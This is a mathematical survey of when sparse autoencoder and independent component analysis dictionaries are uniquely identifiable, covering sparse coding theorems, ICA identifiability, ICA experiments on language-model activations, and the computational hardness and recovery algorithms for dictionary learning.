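For five atoms in four dimensions, the planes of the pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $\{3,4\}$, $\{4,5\}$ and $\{5,1\}$ are enough without the other five. Each atom lies on two of these planes and is the only atom on both. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) turns this into a general condition, the singleton intersection property, which is the formal meaning of rich supports. It requires that, for each atom, the supports that contain it have no other atom in common.

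The property can hold with few supports. If we arrange $m$ atoms in a circle and take every set of $k$ consecutive atoms as a support, $m$ supports suffice. When $k = \sqrt m$, we can instead place the atoms in a square grid and use its rows and columns as supports. Each atom is then the only one shared by its row and column, and 128 supports suffice for 4,096 atoms with $k = 64$.

Without the property, uniqueness fails. Suppose trees only ever appear beside sidewalks, though sidewalks also appear alone. Every support that contains the tree atom $a_t$ then also contains the sidewalk atom $a_s$, and for any $c > 0$

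$$z_ta_t+z_sa_s = z_t(a_t-c\,a_s)+(z_s+c\,z_t)\,a_s$$

If the rival atom $a_t - c\,a_s$ replaces $a_t$, every activation can still be represented with the same number of active features, and the new strengths are non-negative if the old ones were. So no amount of such data can identify the tree direction, even though the sidewalk atom may be identifiable. This dependence is weaker than always appearing together, and it is presumably common in language. For instance, text that mentions Wimbledon nearly always concerns tennis.

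Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem assumes that the supports have this property, that every atom belongs to the same number $q$ of them, and that the atoms in any two supports together are linearly independent. This last assumption is weaker than $\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$, because it allows a small dependent set of atoms as long as no two supports together contain the whole set. In their example, the atoms $e_1,\dots,e_5$ and $e_1+e_3+e_5$ are arranged in a circle in that order, and the supports are the pairs of neighbouring atoms. The last atom is the sum of three others, so the spark is 4 and 2-sparse codes are not always unique, but the data still determine the dictionary.

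The theorem also allows the rival to be larger than $A$. With $\bar m$ atoms in the rival, each support needs more than $(k-1)\binom{\bar m}{k}$ codes, any $k$ of them independent. The rival can't have fewer atoms than $A$, and if it has more, it must still contain at least

$$m-(q-1)(\bar m-m)$$

of the true ones. In the circular arrangement $q = k$, so with $m = 4096$ and $k = 40$ every surplus atom costs 39 guaranteed ones. Ten surplus atoms leave 3,706 guaranteed, and beyond 4,201 atoms in total the theorem guarantees nothing. People often compare SAEs that differ in width by a factor of two or more, a situation that a separate theorem of Peng and colleagues addresses.

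A fixed limit on sparsity is not essential either. Garfinkle and Hillar extended the result to rival dictionaries whose codes are chosen to minimise the total number of nonzero entries over the whole dataset, and which may therefore use more than $k$ atoms on some inputs. This criterion is closer to the original SAE penalty, which limits average activity but sums strengths instead of counting nonzero entries. The extension needs even more codes per support.

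### Enough data?

Here is what the theorems require for the five-atom example and for Nelson and colleagues' SAE on Pythia-160M.

| Theorem | Codes needed | $m=5$, $k=2$ | $m=4096$, $k=40$ | Rival dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | $k+1$ on every support | 30 | $10^{98}$ | Same size, exactly $k$ active, same conditions as $A$ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random strengths | $k+1$ on every support | 30 | $10^{98}$ | Same size, at most $k$ active |
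| Hillar and Sommer, any suitable $A$ | $k\binom{m}{k}$ on every support | 200 | $4\times10^{194}$ | Same size, at most $k$ active |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, circular supports | $(k-1)\binom{m}{k}+1$ on each of $m$ supports | 55 | $5\times10^{101}$ | Same size as counted here, at most $k$ active |

An SAE may see about $5\times10^8$ tokens in training, but there are about $3\times10^{96}$ possible supports, so almost none of them can occur. If all supports were equally likely, the chance that even two of the tokens shared a support would be below one in $10^{79}$, and no support would have enough tokens to span its 40-dimensional subspace. In practice, some supports must recur far more than others, but many can never occur because their features exclude each other. The premise that every support occurs is therefore false for language models.

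Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem removes that premise but still requires an unrealistic amount of data. It needs only 4,096 supports, yet the total number of codes is larger than in Hillar and Sommer's random version, because the pigeonhole argument has to allow for a rival dictionary that spreads the activations from each true subspace thinly over all $10^{96}$ of its own supports. If we assume that the rival also uses only 4,096 supports, each true support needs $39 \times 4096 + 1$ codes, and the total drops to about $6.5\times10^8$. That is close to the number of activations SAEs are trained on, but every token would have to have one of 4,096 fixed lists of features, which is hard to believe.

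None of these counts is a minimum, but comparing unknowns with equations gives a rough lower limit. The $m$ atoms have $m(d-1)$ unknown coordinates once we fix their scales, and each activation gives $d-k$ equations because it lies on a $k$-dimensional subspace. Uniqueness should therefore need at least about $m(d-1)/(d-k)$ activations, which is 8 for the five-atom example and about 4,300 for the SAE. The SAE's actual token count is about 100,000 times its lower limit but almost 90 orders of magnitude below the smallest count proven to guarantee uniqueness.

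The number of samples needed is probably nearer the lower limit. Hillar and Sommer note that in computer experiments dictionary learning succeeds with less data than their bounds require. Garfinkle and Hillar ran simulations with small sets of supports, and the probability that their pigeonhole step succeeds rose quickly toward one once the sample passed a small fraction of the guaranteed number. They compare this to the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough to make a match likely, although certainty takes hundreds. How many samples are necessary remains an open problem. The theorems therefore don't prove that SAE features are unique, but the shortage of data doesn't show that they aren't.

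### Approximate reconstruction

The theorems so far assume exact reconstruction, which SAEs never achieve. Garfinkle and Hillar's result also covers noise. If a rival of the same size reproduces every true activation $Az$ to within $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, then after reordering and rescaling each rival atom $b_j$ satisfies

$$\|a_j-b_j\|\le C_1\,\varepsilon$$

If the spark also exceeds $2k$, a similar bound applies to the codes. Halving the reconstruction error halves the possible error in the atoms, and Garfinkle and Hillar say this linear relationship is essentially the best possible. They illustrated it with 64 standard image-compression patterns, mixed eight at a time. As they added noise, a fitted dictionary gradually diverged from the originals.

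How useful the promise is depends on the constant:

$$C_1=\frac{(q+1)\,\max_j\|a_j\|}{(1-\xi)\,L}$$

The number $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when the subspaces meet at shallow angles, so that a small tilt in one moves the line where they meet a long way. $L$ measures how close any $k$ activations with the same support are to being linearly dependent. The constant therefore grows if atoms overlap heavily or if some activations nearly duplicate others.

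The theorem needs about $10^{98}$ codes on each support, but more data makes $L$ smaller. If the codes have length at most one, two of them must be within 0.0071 of each other, because a 40-dimensional unit ball cannot hold that many points spaced further apart. For well-separated atoms of length one and circular supports, this alone makes $C_1$ at least about 40,000. The theorem then applies only if every reconstruction is within about 0.00002 of the true activation, which is far closer than SAEs get. Garfinkle and Hillar note that their analysis assumes worst-case noise, and that typical noise may do much less damage.

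The constant is also hard to compute for a given dictionary. Finding $L$ is NP-hard in general, and finding $\xi$ takes exponentially many steps unless $q$ is fixed. In principle, we could use the theorem to certify that a candidate dictionary is unique up to noise, but the computation is infeasible for a dictionary as large as an SAE's.

### Uniqueness without repeated supports

Some results need far less data because they make different assumptions about the codes or the rival. If each feature sometimes appears alone, we can look for the atoms directly instead of finding subspaces first. Georgiev and Cichocki's *Sparseness Theorems and Sparse Representation of Signals* requires that each atom be the only active one in at least two activations, and that no activation with several active atoms be parallel to any other activation. Parallel activations then reveal the atoms and their number.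 For 4,096 atoms, 8,192 such activations are enough, and the others can be as dense as we like. But tokens with only one active feature are probably rare in a language model.

Other results add a criterion for choosing among the rival dictionaries. *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (2015) describes work by Gribonval and Schnass on the dictionary that minimises the sum of the absolute strengths. They proved that, for $m = d$ and sufficiently separated atoms, on the order of $m\log m$ samples are enough with high probability. For 768 atoms, $m\log m$ is about 5,100, which must be multiplied by an unstated constant. Geng and colleagues extended the analysis to overcomplete dictionaries. The guarantee is local, which means that no dictionary near the true one scores better, but a very different one might. It also assumes random codes in which each feature switches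 on independently of the others.

Some researchers also minimise the volume that the atoms span, to rule out dictionaries far from the true one as well. *BLISS* (2026) describes a uniqueness result of this kind for dictionaries whose atoms are all linearly independent. A set built from the codes must be spread out enough to contain the unit sphere, but no particular support has to occur.

*Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) gives a version for overcomplete dictionaries, with a sample count of order $(m^2/d)\log(m^2/d)$. When $m > d$, its condition as stated requires any two features to have matching signs in every code where both are active, and also to have opposite signs in every such code. Both can be true only if no two features are ever active together, so the theorem doesn't cover superposition with several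 features active at once.

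## Uniqueness from statistical independence

Sparse dictionary theorems rely on zeros in the code for uniqueness, and most of them need the same supports to recur many times. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead assumes that the entries of $z$ are statistically independent random variables, so knowing how strongly some features are active gives no information about the rest. The features can be arbitrarily dense. Engineers use ICA to separate voices recorded by several microphones, each of which picks up a different weighted sum of the speakers.

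We first consider the case $m = d$ with an invertible $A$. Independent features are uncorrelated, which is enough to determine about half of the unknowns in $A$. To use this, we whiten the activations: we subtract their mean and apply a linear map that gives them variance one in every direction. If we also scale each feature to variance one, the dictionary $\tilde A$ of the whitened data satisfies $\tilde A\tilde A^\top = I$, so it is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. For $d = 768$, whitening reduces the 589,824 unknown entries of $A$ to 294,528 unknown angles.

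Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2013), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, use points scattered evenly through a box to illustrate the limits of covariance. Principal component analysis can find the sides of a rotated box from the covariance if their lengths differ, but it fails if the box is sheared. Whitening turns the sheared box into a rotated cube, which has the same variance in every direction, so the covariance can't identify its axes. The fourth moments identify them because they still differ between the cube's sides and its diagonals.

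### Why Gaussian features are the exception

Independence does not uniquely determine two Gaussian features. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, their joint density is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$. This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation and reflection leave it unchanged. The variables $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$ are therefore also independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, and no amount of data can show which pair is the correct one.

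*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) proved that if $A$ is invertible and the features are independent and not constant, the dictionary is identifiable exactly when at most one feature is Gaussian.

The proof uses a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich found separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. If another dictionary $B$ with independent features $r$ gives the same activations, then $r = Cz$ with $C = B^{-1}A$, so the entries of $r$ are independent weighted sums of the entries of $z$. If a column of $C$ had two nonzero entries, the corresponding feature would appear in two of these sums and have to be Gaussian. So each non-Gaussian feature appears in only one entry of $r$. If only one feature is Gaussian, it also appears in only one entry, because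 two entries that shared only that feature would be correlated. $C$ can therefore only reorder and rescale the features.

*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a more direct proof. The joint density of independent variables is the product of their individual densities, so its logarithm is a sum of single-variable functions and its mixed second derivatives are zero. A rotation that mixes two of the variables keeps those derivatives at zero only if both log densities have the same constant second derivative, which makes both variables Gaussian.

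Sparse features meet Comon's non-Gaussianity condition, since a variable that is exactly zero on most inputs cannot be Gaussian. The theorem also covers cases where sparsity cannot identify the features, such as the two-atom example with inputs that mix both features freely. If the two strengths are independent and at most one is Gaussian, only the true atoms give independent codes.

### Finding the axes by kurtosis

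Suppose two independent features are each active on 10% of inputs, with standard Gaussian strengths when active. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are compared with a Gaussian's. For a variable with mean zero it is

$$\frac{\mathbb E[z^4]}{\mathbb E[z^2]^2}-3$$

and a Gaussian has a value of zero. For either feature $\mathbb E[z^2] = 0.1$ and $\mathbb E[z^4] = 0.1\times3 = 0.3$, so the excess kurtosis is $0.3/0.01 - 3 = 27$.

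After whitening, we look at the data along a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first feature's axis. Fourth cumulants, which equal excess kurtosis when the variance is one, add up over independent variables and scale with the fourth power of the weights. The excess kurtosis along that direction is therefore

$$27\,(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$$

Excess kurtosis is 27 along either true axis, 25.4 at 10 degrees away from one, and 13.5 for an equal mixture at 45 degrees. An algorithm that rotates the axis until kurtosis stops rising ends up on one of the original features. An equal mixture of 40 such features has an excess kurtosis of only 0.68, because sums of many independent variables are nearly Gaussian. FastICA, a widely used algorithm, searches for non-Gaussian directions in this way, usually with a measure less sensitive to outliers than kurtosis.

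Kurtosis can fail to detect features that are clearly not Gaussian. An on-off feature that is active on about 21% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of exactly zero, but its third cumulant, which measures skew, is nonzero and would distinguish it from a Gaussian. Goyal and colleagues use a theorem of Marcinkiewicz to show that some higher-order cumulant always distinguishes a non-Gaussian feature, because only a Gaussian has finitely many nonzero cumulants.

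### More features than dimensions

When $m > d$, the argument with $C$ no longer works because we cannot invert the dictionary. But Kagan, Linnik and Rao proved in the 1970s that if no two atoms are parallel, the activations determine the atoms of all the non-Gaussian features. *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) brought this result into ICA. If no feature is Gaussian, an overcomplete dictionary is identifiable exactly when no two of its atoms are parallel.

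This condition is weak. It allows two atoms to have a cosine similarity of 0.999, and a million atoms to lie in one plane. Uniqueness doesn't require any support to recur or $m$ to be known in advance, because any other decomposition with independent non-Gaussian features and no parallel atoms contains the same atoms.

To see why, take the characteristic function of $x$, which is the Fourier transform of its distribution. Its logarithm $\Psi_x$ turns sums of independent variables into sums of functions:

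$$\Psi_x(u) = \sum_{j=1}^m \Psi_{z_j}(a_j^\top u)$$

The term for atom $a_j$ doesn't change if we shift $u$ perpendicular to $a_j$. Suppose a rival dictionary has an atom $b$ that isn't parallel to any $a_j$. We set the two sums equal, shift $u$ perpendicular to one of the other atoms and subtract, which removes that atom's term. The term for $b$ remains as a difference, as long as the shift isn't also perpendicular to $b$. Repeating this for every other atom leaves only a repeated difference of the function for $b$, which must equal zero. A continuous function whose repeated differences vanish is a polynomial, and by Marcinkiewicz's theorem a variable with a polynomial $\Psi$ is either Gaussian or constant. So every non-Gaussian feature in the rival dictionary has an atom parallel to one of the original atoms.

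The catch is that the proof uses the exact distribution of $x$. With a finite sample we need statistics that we can estimate, and cumulants are the usual choice. The fourth-order cumulant of $x$ is a $d\times d\times d\times d$ array, or tensor, that describes how coordinates vary together beyond what their covariances explain. If the features are independent, it is

$$\kappa_4(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m \kappa_4(z_j)\; a_j\otimes a_j\otimes a_j\otimes a_j$$

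where the entry at position $(p,q,r,s)$ of each product is the product of those four coordinates of $a_j$. The covariance is a similar sum of matrices $a_ja_j^\top$, but many different sets of vectors give the same matrix. Higher-order tensors are much more rigid. A condition due to Kruskal, in its fourth-order form, guarantees that the decomposition is unique if every feature has a nonzero fourth cumulant and

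$$4\,(\mathrm{spark}(A)-1)\ge 2m+3$$

With $d = 768$, it allows at most 1,534 atoms, so it does not apply to an SAE with 4,096 latents. It also requires knowing the spark.

Goyal and colleagues replaced it with a condition that is easier to meet and check. At fourth order, the matrices $a_ja_j^\top$ must be linearly independent, which is possible for up to $d(d+1)/2$ atoms, or 295,296 when $d = 768$. To test a dictionary with unit-length atoms, we can square every cosine between two atoms, arrange the squares in an $m\times m$ matrix and check whether the matrix is invertible. This test is fast for 4,096 atoms, unlike the tests for spark and restricted isometry.

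The algorithm builds two fourth-order tensors from derivatives of $\Psi_x$ at random points. Both contain the same atoms but with different weights, $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_j$. Flattening them into $d^2\times d^2$ matrices gives $B\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu)B^\top$ and $B\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)B^\top$, where column $j$ of $B$ lists the entries of $a_ja_j^\top$. Multiplying the first matrix by the pseudoinverse of the second gives a matrix whose eigenvectors are the columns of $B$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j/\lambda_j$. If these ratios all differ, each eigenvector gives one atom. Gaussian noise with unknown covariance doesn't affect the tensors, because it contributes nothing to cumulants above the second order.

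This was the first algorithm for overcomplete ICA with a proven polynomial bound on time and samples. The bound is a polynomial in several quantities, one of which is at least $m^6$ in the fourth-order version. For $m = 4096$, $m^6$ is about $5\times10^{21}$, which is far less than most of the sparse coding theorems require but still about ten trillion times the number of tokens an SAE trains on.

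Comon's theorem allows one Gaussian feature, and *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2026) determines when an overcomplete dictionary remains identifiable with such a feature. The Gaussian feature's atom does not affect the higher cumulants, so it can be recovered only from the covariance. The condition is that no linear combination of the matrices $a_ja_j^\top$ equals $bb^\top$ for a direction $b$ other than those of the atoms $a_j$.

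The atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ fail this test, because for $b = (1,2)$

$$bb^\top = -a_1a_1^\top+2\,a_2a_2^\top+2\,a_3a_3^\top$$

Wang and Seigal construct an example with the atoms above. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be exponential variables and $g_1$ and $g_2$ standard Gaussians, all independent. With these atoms, the features $s_1$, $s_2-g_1+g_2$ and $g_1+g_2$ give the activation $(s_1+g_1+g_2,\; s_2+2g_2)$. The features $s_1+g_1$, $s_2$ and $g_2$ give the same activation if the third atom is changed to $(1,2)$. The features within each set are independent, so one cannot tell from the data whether the third atom is $(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$.

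Such failures are rare unless the dictionary has far more atoms than the space has dimensions. Wang and Seigal prove that almost every dictionary with at most $d(d-1)/2$ atoms passes the test, which for $d = 768$ means up to 294,528 atoms. Nobody knows a polynomial-time way to check a particular dictionary, so in practice this bound is a rule of thumb.

### Directions, distributions and values

Eriksson and Koivunen proved separate theorems for identifiability, uniqueness and separability. Roughly, a model is identifiable if the data determine the atoms, unique if the data also determine the distribution of each feature's strength, and separable if a linear map can recover the strengths themselves. When $m = d$ and the dictionary is identifiable, all three hold, because $A^{-1}x$ gives the feature strengths for every input. In the overcomplete case, identifiability no longer guarantees the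 other two.

Take four atoms in a plane, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with independent non-Gaussian features. No two are parallel, so the atoms are identifiable. But

$$2\,a_1a_1^\top+2\,a_2a_2^\top = a_3a_3^\top+a_4a_4^\top$$

If the strengths of the first two features each include an independent Gaussian part with variance 2, we can remove those parts and add independent Gaussian parts with variance 1 to the other two features. The distribution of $x$ and all four atoms stay the same, but the distribution of every feature changes. This exchange is impossible if the features are exactly sparse, because a feature that is zero on most inputs can't include an independent Gaussian part. Adding independent Gaussian noise to a variable leaves no single value with positive probability.

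Even perfect knowledge of the atoms and the distributions doesn't determine the code of a single input, as we saw earlier with the activation $(1,1)$. Wang and Seigal note that for $m > d$ we can no longer recover the sources, though we may still recover the dictionary. Identifying which features are active in a particular sentence therefore requires sparsity as well. One could use independence to find the dictionary and then a condition such as $\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$ to determine the codes.

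### When features are not independent

Features such as Wimbledon and tennis are far from independent, so standard ICA must return a wrong atom for at least one of them. It whitens the data first, which forces its components to be uncorrelated, but the true features stay correlated however we rescale them.

In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis tested ICA on data generated from one independent feature and a pair of features that depended on each other. None of three common ICA algorithms recovered the original dictionary in 100 runs each, though two of them did separate the pair from the single feature.

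Independent subspace analysis looks for groups of features that are independent of one another and that no linear map can split into smaller independent groups. Theis proved that every distribution with a finite covariance has such a decomposition, with all Gaussian directions together in one additional group, and that it is unique up to the order of the groups and an invertible linear map within each one. In a group of two, for example, rotating or shearing the atoms gives an equally valid decomposition. Under some conditions, we can find the groups by running ordinary ICA and then sorting its components into groups. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (2006) proves this for groups with elliptical symmetry, among others.

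Language poses a difficulty because groups of dependent features may be enormous. Wimbledon depends on tennis, tennis on sport, and sport on news, and a chain like this could easily link most of the features in a model. If it links all of them, the whole activation is a single group, and the uniqueness theorem does not establish that any individual feature is unique.

Individual features can be identifiable even if they are not fully independent. Independence makes every off-diagonal entry of the features' cumulant tensors zero, but Mesters and Zwiernik's *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) shows that a smaller set of zeros can be enough. For example, it covers features that share a common variance, such as strengths that all scale with a random volume setting. These features are dependent, since a loud input makes every active feature strong, but we can still identify them.

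*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows how far the independence assumption can be relaxed. When $m = d$, the dictionary is identifiable in all but special cases if the features are pairwise mean independent, meaning that knowing the strength of one never changes the expected strength of another. If this assumption fails for even one ordered pair of features, no single cumulant tensor identifies the dictionary in general.

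The special cases matter more under pairwise mean independence than they do in ICA. For points spread evenly over a square, the coordinates along the sides are independent. Those along the diagonals are dependent, but each averages zero whatever the other's value, so both pairs of axes are pairwise mean independent. Full independence would pick out the sides. Under the weaker assumption, fourth cumulants can identify the dictionary only if no two features have the same fourth cumulant. In simulations, Ribot and colleagues found that imposing full independence can make estimates worse when the features aren't fully independent, while their weaker condition gave more stable recovery.

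Features with random signs can co-occur at any rate and still be mean independent, because their expected strengths remain zero. But a ReLU SAE models strengths as non-negative. If tennis is active on 1% of inputs, with an average strength of 2 when active, its expected strength is 0.02, and this rises to nearly 2 once we know that Wimbledon is active. So for non-negative features, mean independence practically requires them to co-occur at chance rates, whereas related features in language, such as these two, co-occur much more often.

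All these results also depend on linear mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that if $x = f(z)$ for an arbitrary invertible function $f$, independence alone does not identify the features. Their construction replaces the first coordinate of $x$ by its percentile, the second by its percentile among inputs with the same first coordinate, and so on. The resulting variables are independent for any data, and starting from a rotated $x$ gives a different, equally valid set. Later work restored identifiability with an auxiliary variable, such as a time stamp or class label. If the features are independent given that variable and their distributions change enough with it, the data determine the features up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. Restricting which features affect which coordinates can also help. When only some features are independent of all the others,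 *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) proves, under further assumptions, that those features are identifiable individually and the rest only as groups.

### ICA on language models

Researchers applied ICA to word embeddings before they tried it seriously on the inner layers of language models. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) tested how well only the few largest components of each word's embedding predicted human ratings of word similarity. With one component per word, the average correlation over six datasets was 0.21 for ICA and 0.10 for principal component analysis. With ten, it was 0.39 and 0.27. With all 300, both reached 0.48, so ICA had concentrated the same information in fewer components. Other rotations that favour sparse components came close to ICA, at 0.19 with one component and 0.34 with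 ten, so it is hard to attribute ICA's advantage to independence in particular.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, fitted ICA to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. On GPT-2 Small's raw activations, FastICA converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation to the same length raised this to 8, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged raised it to 10. Liu and Han halved the number of components in the remaining layers until the fit succeeded. Unusually long activations evidently caused much of the trouble. The components that never converged could also come from nearly Gaussian directions or groups of dependent features, for which ICA has no clear answer in theory. The scaling also departs from the ICA model, because dividing all of an input's feature strengths by one number makes them dependent.

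The components were easy to interpret. Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each of the three models, and annotators found a usable label for 142 of the 150, with high confidence for 127. A second expert tested those 127 labels on new prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. For instance, one component in GPT-2 Small scored 21.5 on a sentence about video-game tactics and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about a dinner. On a standard benchmark for predicting concepts from a few features, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than principal component analysis.

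Comparing the components with SAE latents bears more directly on uniqueness, since two methods that both recovered the true atoms would agree. Liu and Han matched each component to the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine. Among the components they had labelled, the middle example in each model had a cosine of 0.42 to 0.44, the best 0.68 to 0.75 and the worst about 0.1. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 30,000 random atoms would be about 0.15. The typical match is therefore well above chance but far below the cosine of 1 that identical atoms would give.

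Full agreement was not possible, because standard ICA returns at most $d$ components. Suppose there are 4,096 independent features with random atoms in 768 dimensions. An average input activates 40 of them, and their strengths when active are Gaussian. Each feature has an excess kurtosis of about 304, but projecting the activation onto its atom also picks up interference from the other features, which lowers the excess kurtosis to about 7.7. Along a random direction, it is about 0.2. The atoms therefore still stand out, but ICA can return at most 768 directions, and these must be orthogonal in the whitened space even though the atoms are not.

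Liu and Han's kurtosis measurements partly fit this picture. Random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE decoder directions were clearly less so, and ICA directions were the least Gaussian of all. ICA's lead is unsurprising because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison also favours ICA because it uses the directions ICA reads components from but the directions an SAE writes latents to, and in an overcomplete dictionary the best direction for reading a feature is generally not its atom. The raised kurtosis of SAE directions is more informative, since SAE training doesn't reward kurtosis directly. We would expect it if SAE latents lie near sparse, non-Gaussian features, but it could also arise if those features weren't independent.

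## Finding the dictionary in reasonable time

Knowing that only one dictionary fits the activations doesn't tell us how to find it. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) proves that finding the dictionary with the sparsest codes for a given set of activations is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this for every dataset in polynomial time.

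The problem is hard even when $m = d$. The dictionary then has an inverse $B$ and the codes are $z = Bx$, so we need to find the invertible matrix that leaves the fewest nonzero entries when it multiplies the activations. This task, called matrix sparsification, is NP-hard. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015) gave another proof of this in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, by reduction from a graph problem called densest cut. Approximating the minimum is also hard. Under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Tillmann showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a number of nonzero entries within a factor of $2^{(\log d)^{1-\varepsilon}}$ of the minimum, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. This factor grows faster than any power of $\log d$.

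These results concern worst-case data, and a network's activations may be much easier. The algorithms with recovery guarantees all assume random codes, and most also assume well-separated atoms.

### Sparse rows in a square dictionary

Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are $p$ activations, and $Z$ the matrix whose columns are their codes, so that $X = AZ$. Each row of $Z$ lists one feature's strengths across the inputs. If $A$ is invertible, the rows of $X$ and the rows of $Z$ span the same space. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, search this space for its sparsest vectors.

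With the earlier atoms $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, four inputs with codes $(3,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have activations whose first coordinates are $(3,2,1,1)$ and whose second coordinates are $(0,2,0,1)$. The second list equals the second feature's strengths. Subtracting it from the first list gives $(3,0,1,0)$, the first feature's strengths. Any combination of the two lists that mixes the features has four nonzero entries instead of two.

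The same happens in larger samples. If two features are each active on 10% of inputs, independently of each other, a mixture of them is active on about 19%. Spielman and colleagues used this to prove that on the order of $d\log d$ activations determine a square dictionary with high probability, provided the alternatives are limited to dictionaries whose features are each active no more often than the most active true feature. Fewer activations would hardly be enough, since every feature must appear at least once. The theorems on repeated supports require many more activations because they have to allow for awkward arrangements that random, independent codes rule out.

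To find the sparse rows, Spielman and colleagues replace the number of nonzero entries with the sum of absolute values, which turns the search into a linear program:

$$\min_w \|w^\top X\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top x_j = 1$$

The constraint uses one of the activations, $x_j$, and rules out the trivial solution $w = 0$. Substituting $v = A^\top w$ turns the problem into minimising $\|v^\top Z\|_1$ subject to $v^\top z_j = 1$. The minimum usually puts all the weight in $v$ on the feature that is strongest in $z_j$, and $v^\top Z$ is then that feature's row of $Z$, rescaled. In the example, the first activation gives the constraint $3w_1 = 1$. The minimum is at $w = (\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, which gives $(1, 0, \tfrac13, 0)$, a third of the first feature's row.

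The algorithm solves one such program for each activation, keeps the $d$ sparsest independent rows and computes $A$ from them. If the two largest strengths in $z_j$ are nearly equal, the program may not isolate a single feature. Using the sum of two activations as the constraint helps, because a feature that is active in both can be clearly stronger than the others. The method recovers the whole dictionary with high probability from on the order of $d^2\log^2 d$ activations, or about 26 million for $d = 768$, as long as $k$ is at most of order $\sqrt d$.

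Above that level, spreading the weight evenly over all $k$ features active in $z_j$ gives a lower objective than putting it all on one feature. Each feature then has weight of order $1/k$, and another input shares about $k^2/d$ of them. With random signs, the weighted contributions of the shared features add up to about $(1/k)\sqrt{k^2/d} = 1/\sqrt d$ per input. Putting all the weight on one feature gives about $k/d$ per input, because the feature is active on that fraction of inputs. This is lower only while $k < \sqrt d$. Spielman and colleagues proved that the method fails once $k$ exceeds a multiple of $\sqrt{d\log d}$.

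In their simulations, with $d$ between 10 and 60 and the number of active features $k$ up to 10, a variant of the algorithm solved nearly every case except those with $d = 10$ and $k \ge 6$. Two popular methods without guarantees, K-SVD and online dictionary learning, sometimes got stuck on wrong dictionaries even with quite sparse codes and five restarts. The guarantee requires exact reconstruction, so it doesn't cover noisy activations.

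*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) allows $k$ to be a constant fraction of $d$. It replaces the linear constraint with a spherical one, which makes the problem non-convex. Its trust-region method, which repeatedly minimises a simple local model of the objective within a limited radius, still reaches a good approximation to some row of $Z$ from any starting point. A linear program then makes the row exact, and the algorithm removes it and looks for the next. The companion paper, *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (2015), describes this as the first polynomial-time recovery of square dictionaries at such densities. But according to *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov and White, 2022), the theorem needs more than about $d^8$ activations, which is about $10^{23}$ for $d = 768$.

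### Grouping activations that share an atom

An overcomplete dictionary has no inverse. The $d$ rows of $X$ span too small a space to contain all $m$ rows of $Z$, so searching for sparse rows no longer works. In *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013) instead try to find all the activations that contain a given atom before they know the atom itself.

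The algorithm begins by comparing activations in pairs. Suppose all nonzero strengths are $+1$ or $-1$. If two activations share exactly one atom, that atom adds $+1$ or $-1$ to their inner product. The other atoms add interference, which is small if $k$ is small and the atoms are nearly orthogonal. The algorithm links two activations when their inner product is above $\tfrac12$ in absolute value. With high probability, every linked pair shares an atom.

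A link between two activations doesn't identify the atom they share. One activation could share "tennis" with a second and "England" with a third. To check whether three activations have an atom in common, the algorithm counts how many other activations link to all three. If the three share an atom, a new activation links to all of them with probability at least $k/2m$, because any activation that contains that atom will usually do so. If they don't, the new activation needs more than one atom to link to all three. With $m = 4096$ and $k = 10$, the probability is at least 0.12% when the three share an atom, and at most about 0.04% when they don't and have just two separate overlaps.

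If a pair of activations shares exactly one atom, the activations that pass this test together with the pair form that atom's cluster. A pair that shares two atoms produces a larger set, which the algorithm deletes when it finds a smaller set containing the same pair.

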